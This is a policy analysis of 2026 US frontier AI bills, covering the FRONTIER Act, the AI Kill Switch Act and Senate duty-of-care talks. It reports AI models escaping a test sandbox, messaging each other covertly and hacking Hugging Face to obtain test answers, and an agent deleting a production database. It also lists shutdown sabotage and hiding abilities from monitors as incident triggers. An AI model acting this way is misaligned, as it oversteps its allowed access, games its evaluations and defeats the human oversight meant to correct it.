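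The weakest part of the design is the trigger for suspending a model. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is already a chance of future harm, so a model that might help someone build a nerve agent next year arguably presents one today. On this reading, "imminent" would add almost nothing, and the Secretary could suspend any model that presented a catastrophic risk. A court would probably interpret the word more narrowly, but it could not rule on the question until a final order had been issued.

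The requirement for technical evidence is also easy to avoid. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final finding only if the department has already published relevant methods, and the bill does not require it to publish any.

### The only federal route

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the emergency section. Officials could not rely on another statute unless that statute expressly referred to this section. If they tried, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

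The background to this clause is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 order, which used export controls against Anthropic's models. Six days later, Obernolte, Franklin and two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick in a letter for the legal authority, technical criteria and review process behind the decision, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Obernolte and Franklin then sponsored a bill that would give the Secretary a clearer power than export law did, and would add deadlines, a hearing and a duty to explain.

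However, the clause might not have stopped the June order, because it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and a future Secretary could do the same. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the government's real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack. If courts read "catastrophic risk" narrowly, officials would have more room to restrict models on other grounds.

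### What changed from the June draft

Most of the duties came from the draft, but the sponsors changed who would have them and who would enforce them.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Model and incident reports | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue | All frontier developers |
| Frontier AI framework | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
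| IVO review of precautions | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary, with no money authorized |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce Secretary |
| Protection for whistleblowers | If they report violations of federal AI law | None |
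| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Those on three subjects, permanently |

Some of these changes weakened the bill. A developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed an IVO under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would need only the yearly check that it had followed its own framework.

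The loss of whistleblower protection is harder to explain, because critics of the draft had asked for more of it. The bill would not stop a company from firing an employee for reporting a critical safety incident. It would, however, require the Commerce Department to create a confidential way for any member of the public, including employees, to report one, so ARI went slightly too far in saying that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations.

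The new regulator also looks fragile. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one line in the bill's definitions establishes the office. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, IVO licenses and model changes. The June draft gave CAISI money and special authority to pay technical experts more, but the July bill gives the new office neither. The office could charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

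King was less troubled that the bill no longer included CAISI. He thought CAISI could supply test methods to government and industry while other officials handled licensing and enforcement, though he wanted Congress to invest heavily in the center.

The commentary on LessWrong also points out broken cross-references, one of which affects enforcement. The list of violations that carry a fine leaves out the section on keeping records. It instead includes the section before it, which a developer cannot violate because it only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. A developer that destroyed its assessment records might owe no fine. Committees routinely correct mistakes like this.

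### Who checks the checkers

Congress would leave most technical judgments to the IVOs, which King considers the bill's greatest strength. A technical standard written into law could soon be obsolete, while an IVO can change its methods as models change. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them.

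The problem is that developers choose and pay the IVOs. Charlie Bullock had warned that under Illinois' law, auditors paid by developers would compete to give their clients the least trouble. King expects competition to work better under the FRONTIER Act, since no developer wants an IVO that is slow, incompetent or overpriced. But a developer in a hurry might welcome a fast, cheap IVO that never found anything wrong.

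The main counterweight is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed a different arrangement. Developers would still choose accredited verifiers for some work, but the government would also examine developers and assign audits. This would weaken verifiers' incentive to please the developers who hire them. It would also require a government office with enough expertise to run the examinations, which the July bill does little to create.

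The sponsors kept the June draft's immunity for IVOs, which covers everything except willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. In such cases, victims could not demand documents from the IVO until a judge had ruled on any request to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the law and the department's rules would be immune by definition, and owners of damaged property could not sue it.

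There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than any auditing firm could pay or insure against, and without immunity perhaps no one would apply for a license. But the bill protects careless IVOs as well as unlucky ones, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on an IVO that do not depend on the Commerce Department. Victims could still sue the developer under state law. Representative Trahan's office mentioned the immunity in its June summary but left it out of its July section-by-section summary.

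### What states would lose and keep

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: telling the public or the state about catastrophic risks, submitting to outside audits of how they handle those risks, and reporting safety incidents. The sponsors chose these areas because the bill itself regulates them. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. This is close to the narrower exchange Bullock recommended in response to the June draft.

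States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI. They could not use their rules for AI users to impose duties on developers over training, testing or release. Their power to protect minors has no such limit, so a state could apparently protect children by requiring a developer to change how it trains a chatbot. The bill would also preserve Texas' ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, which Bullock expected the June draft to override.

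States might even keep the power to regulate catastrophic risk directly, because the three areas cover disclosure, auditing and reporting, but not a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A state that passed such a ban could not make developers hire an auditor or obtain a state certificate to show that they had complied. It could also expect a long lawsuit, because a court might decide that Congress meant to leave the whole subject to federal law.

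Elsewhere the text is broader than the sponsors' description. The audit and disclosure provisions refer to catastrophic risk throughout, but the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum harm and no requirement that the model be a frontier model. A state law requiring the maker of a medical AI system to report injuries to patients could fall within those words. ARI raised this concern about laws protecting patients and consumers. The section's heading refers to frontier AI, which would help a state argue for a narrower reading, but fixing the text would be safer.

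The bill would also bar states from making developers report serious failures of a model's safeguards, an item the sponsors had removed from the federal reporting duty. If a safeguard failed without any theft of weights, loss of control or catastrophe, no government could require the developer to report it under a law aimed at AI developers.

### The response to the bill

The narrower ban won over some of the draft's opponents. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the June version, according to King. The consumer group Public Knowledge had also opposed that version, but endorsed the July bill as the best proposal so far. In her office's *ICYMI*, Lori Trahan said her office had taken the group's criticisms seriously and worked with it to address them. Her office argued that the new text covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules address,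 and leaves states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement.

Within a week, Lori Trahan's office collected more praise for the bill in *What They're Saying*. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, called this bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he expected passing it to be difficult. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation would be a good way to build government capacity quickly and learn how companies use their models internally. Several of the quotations included reservations, even though a sponsor's office has reason to pick the most favorable ones. Encode, an advocacy group, said important issues remained. TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it.

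The most serious remaining objection was that the bill, like the June draft, would override state laws on the day it became law, months before most of the federal duties began. The IVO requirement would not begin until a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, and ARI expected the IVO market to take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

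ARI also objected that the override had no end date. The July bill would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but it would do so permanently rather than for three years. Its drafters could not know what states might want to require of much more capable models in 2030. Congress could change the law later, but it had not passed a frontier AI bill in three years of trying, while states had passed three such bills.

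Supporters of the limits on state laws responded by arguing for a single standard. Trahan said developers needed "a single, clear national standard to build on", and Scott Peters preferred uniform rules to a fifty-state patchwork. King added that state laws could contradict one another and force companies to build separate products. That worry is sensible in general, but the three existing state laws are very similar, and a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest terms.

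A federal minimum would also spare developers some duplication without stopping states from going further. In June, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2026) published a letter calling for a "strong federal floor" on which states could build. Its signatories thought Congress should displace state laws in an area only after providing far stronger protection there. The July bill would partly meet that test. Its IVO reviews go beyond anything a state requires, but its 72-hour deadline matches New York's and Illinois', and its yearly audit is much like Illinois'. The sponsors' replies addressed how many laws the bill would displace, but not when the override would begin or why it should be permanent.

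## July and August 2026: the OpenAI incident and the AI Kill Switch Act

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not say whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

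OpenAI had been running an internal test of the models' hacking ability. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses with customers so that it could measure their full ability, and had isolated the test from the internet. The models got past that isolation, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, though no person had told them to.

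OpenAI gave few details at first. According to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Helen Toner, executive director of the Georgetown research center CSET, said the company should share far more so that others could learn from the case. The full technical report came out on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the report and attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

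Many copies of the research model were working on separate tasks, and they found an unauthorized way to leave one another messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed. One copy wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, but the attack went ahead, and it did not improve the models' scores.

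OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some of the same behavior during training in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on July 19, about a week after the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

The models obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but it called the incident a "warning shot". By August 6, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had also hacked other companies during security tests, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a report of a CNBC interview with Lieu.

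### Who would need a kill switch

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the June incident-reporting bill. The Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to maintain a way to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

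The bill would impose duties on a company only if the company met both of its financial tests, though press reports differed on whether one was enough. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A company that had spent $300 million on computing but sold only $200 million worth of access would therefore have no duties.

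The coverage of a dollar threshold also changes with market prices. If cloud prices fell by a fifth, a $120 million training run would cost $96 million and could fall outside the bill, even though the model would be just as capable. The usual threshold of 10^26 operations does not depend on prices.

The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. The bill covers companies that build products on another developer's model, if they earn enough from those products. It leaves out developers that only publish their model weights for anyone to download. Lieu acknowledged this gap on CNBC and called it a difficult problem, because a developer can't fix or recall a model once people have copied it. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

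The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA would update the definitions of the companies and technology covered within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the bill itself specifies them.

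### From an incident to an order

The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident". None of them counts if it happens during red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing":

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
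- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The sponsors promoted the bill as a protection against "catastrophic harm", but its text does not contain the word "catastrophic". Only one of the four triggers requires any harm, and that trigger's thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. The other three would let the government respond to early signs of trouble.

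Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill defines loss of control, but very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a model that obtains its own weights or disables the system monitoring it, but the general definition sets no minimum severity. A shopping assistant that steered customers toward better-reviewed products, when its operator only wanted it to find the cheapest, would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. If companies had to report every such case, CISA would struggle to find the important ones.

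The definition also depends on a model's goal rather than its methods. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login credential problem. The agent's goal may have been what its operator wanted. A lawyer could therefore argue that this was a terrible mistake but not a loss of control, unless the agent also broke one of the specific rules in the bill's examples.

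A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act and seven days under Moran's June bill. The reports would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws, so the public might never hear about an incident unless the company or the government chose to disclose it.

If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take "proportionate" action. The bill mentions options short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending particular users, or moving customers to an earlier version. Lieu wrote that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". But the bill would only require CISA to *consider* a graduated system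 when writing its rules, and a Secretary who thought a full shutdown was proportionate could begin with one.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn affected users, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

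A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This is a faster route to a judge than the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. But the bill does not specify when an order ends or what a company must do to have it lifted.

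Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, in both cases after notice and the chance of a hearing. At the $20 million rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. Companies would owe nothing for trivial violations or technical defects that they corrected within 30 days.

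### Whether the bill would have covered the incident

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in its press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the problems behind the June export controls on Anthropic's models, but the bill's text may cover neither.

The Hugging Face attack appears to fall under the exemption because it began in a structured test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The article adds that the bill concerns systems offered to outside customers, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the attack.

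The government could counter that red-teaming, under the bill, takes place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that the exemption also covers other structured testing, without that condition, and that its test was still running. On the second point, the government could argue that the bill defines covered technology only by its development cost. The requirement to offer such technology to others applies to the company, and OpenAI did offer other models. CISA could probably settle this by rule, since it could rewrite both definitions.

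The government might have had a better case about the events of May, because the unauthorized messages and internet access that OpenAI's team noticed that month occurred during training, which is not obviously testing. If they counted as a loss of control, and if the bill covered internal models, OpenAI would have had to report them by about mid-June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Such an early report might have been more useful than the power to shut down a model afterward.

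The June case fits even less well. Fable 5 had been jailbroken, but it had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused a disaster. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not have issued an order, because the bill allows one only after a covered incident has occurred. The bill also leaves the export-control route open, so officials could go on improvising in the way Lieu criticized. The FRONTIER Act would largely close that route.

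A testing exemption is reasonable because testers try to provoke bad behavior, and a law that treated every success as an emergency would discourage them. But Moran's own June bill had a narrower exemption, which did not excuse a company when a result suggested that the model would behave the same way in public use. The sponsors could have kept that limit, or ended the exemption once a model reaches someone else's computers. Either change would have protected ordinary testing and brought the Hugging Face attack much closer to being covered by the bill.

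### The case against a kill switch

Critics mostly accepted that AI agents could be dangerous but thought a mandatory switch would make things worse. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same access. By this argument, a shutdown mechanism is also a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for.

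The comparison is limited, as CyberScoop partly concedes. The chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, while a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. More importantly, a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would require the company to keep its own controls working, not give the government the means to shut the model down itself.

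A more serious objection is that a shutdown could cause great harm. If banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, turning off a widely used model might do more damage than the incident that prompted the order. The bill directs CISA to consider backup systems and disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but it does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh that disruption before ordering a shutdown.

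A switch could also fail when the government most needed it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out the people trying to stop it by changing the passwords on its own servers. The article recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. A shutdown requirement would do little in that scenario, but it could help earlier, when a model had only begun to evade monitoring. The alternatives can fail too, as did the test environment that OpenAI had designed to contain the models.

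The bill would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability but would not require anyone to test it in advance, a weakness its critics could emphasize more. CISA would have to verify that a shutdown had worked, but only after it had ordered one.

Others worried about the cost to American companies. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, Ibrahim (2026) warned of serious harm to competition and security. Lieu replied on CNBC that the bill would not slow model development, and compared it to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that developers who could stop their agents would win customers who needed reliable control.

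The technical burden is probably small for a company that hosts its own models. The larger burden would fall on customers, especially those abroad, who had to plan for a sudden shutdown. CyberScoop asks why a foreign government would rely on American agents that Washington could order shut down. That worry predates the bill. The day before Lieu introduced it, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a repost of Politico's story.

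CyberScoop also argues that CISA would have too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. Both complaints are fair, but that discretion would let CISA correct for the crude thresholds by revising them every year to reflect what models can do. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object more generally that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill does name the person who decides, but it is much vaguer about whether "shut down such technology" means one version of a model, every version, or every product built on it.

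Lieu cited the June order in response to people who thought the government already had enough power. He wrote that officials had used a trade law never designed for AI emergencies, with no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Several companies had voluntarily agreed to show the government new models before release, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that this would not stop a model that was still in testing.

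The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. As the sponsors describe it, the poll did not measure support for letting a cabinet secretary decide when to use that ability.

### Did the incident produce the bill?

Many reports suggested that the OpenAI incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, states that the sponsors introduced the bill "in light of" OpenAI's admission.

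But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 1:07 p.m. on July 13. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that this was three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight before OpenAI identified its models. OpenAI could not have warned Lieu before then, because it did not connect its models to the attack until July 20. The stamp also ends in the number 13, which is probably the draft's version number. If so, work on the bill had started earlier.

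There is little sign that the sponsors rewrote the bill after the news broke. The introduced bill, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, contains the testing exemption, which was the provision they had most reason to change. The incident therefore can't explain why the bill exists, and it apparently did not change the exemption, though it could have affected what happened next.

| Stage | Date | Timing relative to OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 |
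|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Full text by July 13 | At least eight days before |
| Release and introduction | July 23 | Two days after |
| Press attention | July 23 and 24; Lieu's CNBC interview on August 6 and op-ed on August 14 | After |
| Cosponsors | Moran, by July 23 | Announced two days after; date of agreement unknown |
| Committee action | Referred to House Homeland Security; still there on November 26 | No approval after 18 weeks |

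The release date is the hardest to interpret. Lieu may have moved the introduction up to take advantage of the news, or he may have already planned it for that week. The House usually leaves for its summer recess in late July, so members often introduce bills just before then. The FRONTIER Act came out on the same day after seven weeks of public comment. Without knowing the original plan for the Kill Switch Act, nobody can say whether the incident sped up its release, or by how much.

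On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House met with AI companies to discuss a system for reviewing their models' hacking abilities. President Trump's June 2 order had already given agencies 60 days to design the review, a deadline that fell on August 1, so the meeting was not necessarily a response to the attack.

The incident's effect on attention to the bill is much clearer. Politico's first story on the bill linked it to the OpenAI attack in the headline, and Lieu opened his op-ed with the attack. On CNBC he said the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year. A technical bill about shutdown procedures would probably have received far less coverage a month earlier.

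Support in Congress is harder to measure. The July 13 draft names only Lieu as sponsor, so Moran could have joined after the news. But drafts often leave out cosponsors, and Moran had been working on AI incidents since June. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described it as Lieu and Moran's bill.

Other members did cite the attack to argue for legislation. Lori Trahan called it the latest preview of the catastrophic risk AI could pose without federal standards, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. But she was promoting the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte had also written largely before the attack.

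The Senate also had a kill switch bill, from John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked in 2023 about AI killing everybody. In September, despite two months of alarming news, one senator's objection was enough to block it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*.

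Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He will have more influence over the agenda from January, but the bill will expire by then unless Congress passes it.

### A solution waiting for a problem

Political scientists call an event like the Hugging Face attack a *focusing event*. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes such an event as sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. It can push a problem up the political agenda, especially when organized groups are ready to use it.

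John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a bill can appear so soon afterward. Kingdon distinguished between the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists are working on, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. These mostly develop independently, but occasionally they come together in a *policy window*, a short period when a proposal has a real chance of adoption. Advocates prepare for it by keeping a solution ready and looking for a problem to attach it to.

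The theory therefore predicts that many bills introduced right after a crisis will be based on proposals older than the crisis. For example, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade without agreeing on a law before the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act, which the president signed in August 1990, 17 months after the spill.

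The Kill Switch Act fits this prediction closely. Lieu already had a finished text when a dramatic event occurred, and within two days he was presenting the text as a response. The poor match between the two is further evidence, because someone writing a bill in response to the Hugging Face attack would be unlikely to exempt tests. Lieu may not have stopped to rewrite the bill he already had.

The June export controls on Anthropic may have contributed to the draft. Lieu signed the June 18 letter questioning the controls less than four weeks before the July 13 draft, and the sponsors cite the June order in their press release as one of two reasons for the bill. However, the draft would not have covered the jailbreak that prompted the order.

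Other parts of the record fit Kingdon's theory less well. He thought that one event alone rarely puts a subject on the agenda, and that several similar events are more persuasive. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, yet the bill did not leave committee that summer or fall. The most likely explanation in Kingdon's terms is that the political conditions were missing. It was an election year, and members disagreed about state laws and about which agency should be in charge.

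That explanation may be right, but it also shows how hard the theory is to disprove, because one can always say that the window was open when a bill passes after an event and that some condition was absent when it fails. The July 13 stamp is more useful because it shows that the attack on Hugging Face did not cause Lieu to write the bill. To show that the attack sped up the bill's introduction, we would need to know when he had planned to introduce it.

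Four months is also a short time to judge by. At the same point after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Oil Pollution Act was still more than a year from becoming law. The spill happened early in a two-year session, which left time for committees to act and for the two chambers to settle their differences. OpenAI's disclosure came with less than six months left in the session.

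## September 2026: the Senate talks on a duty of care

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

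Coxon had no incident to describe like the July attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim and, eventually, a technical report. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its models, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

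His main claim was that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. At least one senior colleague agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

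NDTV reported that Hubinger also said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. That danger is hard to address by statute. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, for example, does little about models that have not yet been built.

AI workers had given similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. It reports that after the OpenAI incident in July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, though, the heads of the companies joined in the warnings within days.

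### Why companies asked someone to slow them down

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), he also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slowdown.

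On September 15, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so and did not need the government to tell them. He thought the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated.

Johnson's answer works if each company is free to choose its own speed, but Coxon described a race in which a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to one that doesn't, and the dangerous model is built anyway. On his account, only a rule binding all competitors would let any of them slow down safely. The same reasoning applies between countries, where it helped opponents of regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the Trump administration's view that the United States could not pause because China would not.

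Some Democrats proposed dealing with China directly. Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Such an agreement would answer the objection, but it would take far longer than the few weeks Congress had left before the election.

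### A bill older than the warning

By the time Coxon resigned, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been working on a bill for months. Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on the use-based bill that the committee approved in 2024, and aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on it.

In late July, Punchbowl reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...* Anthropic wanted the bill to make companies tell the public about the risks of their systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, a standing ability to get orders that stop a company from doing something. The company had recent reason to be wary,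 since the department had issued an order against it in June.

Cruz had also considered holding a committee session on AI bills on July 29. According to IAPP, he told Politico in June that he wanted legislation with "a real chance of passing into law" and would pick bills after seeing where the parties could agree. The White House would probably have had to approve the package too.

LaCasse (2026) wrote for IAPP that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the Senate bill, attributing this to sources who had spoken to Semafor. The July report makes that claim very hard to accept. Semafor's own story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), says only that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and describes the bill as already in progress. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill was already being proposed before the event that made it well known.

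### September 10 to September 29

On September 10, Gold's sources thought that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished draft. Klobuchar said Congress needed to "act now and not wait". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company preferred meaningful action to "policy perfection" and that there was, for now, an opportunity to make policy.

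The optimism faded after about a day. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were divided over how far to go. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns two days earlier. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she had previously given the negotiators feedback but was not part of the talks as of mid-September.

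Cantwell's absence was a serious problem for the negotiators. Republicans needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and many Democrats would look to Cantwell, as the committee's senior member, before supporting a bill in its area. Klobuchar could negotiate for herself but couldn't promise other Democrats' votes.

Reuters published the main details on September 14. The same day, Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the country's position in the AI race. A day later, he was less sure the bill would make any progress. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican whip, said he did not see a solution that would get a vote, and mentioned the short calendar and other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch.

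On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and wanted to move forward, but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The committee would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

### What a duty of care would have added

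A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Drivers, for example, have one toward other people on the road. The duty normally matters after an accident, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the driver was careful enough.

The senators were discussing a version that could apply earlier. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) reported that under it the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen's sources were a Senate aide and a lobbyist familiar with the talks, and the terms were still changing.

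A duty of care might have closed the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act, which would not make a developer fix inadequate precautions. Under such a duty, a developer that took inadequate precautions would be breaking the law, regardless of its published plan. Malo Bourgon of MIRI had suggested something similar to the Senate in 2023.

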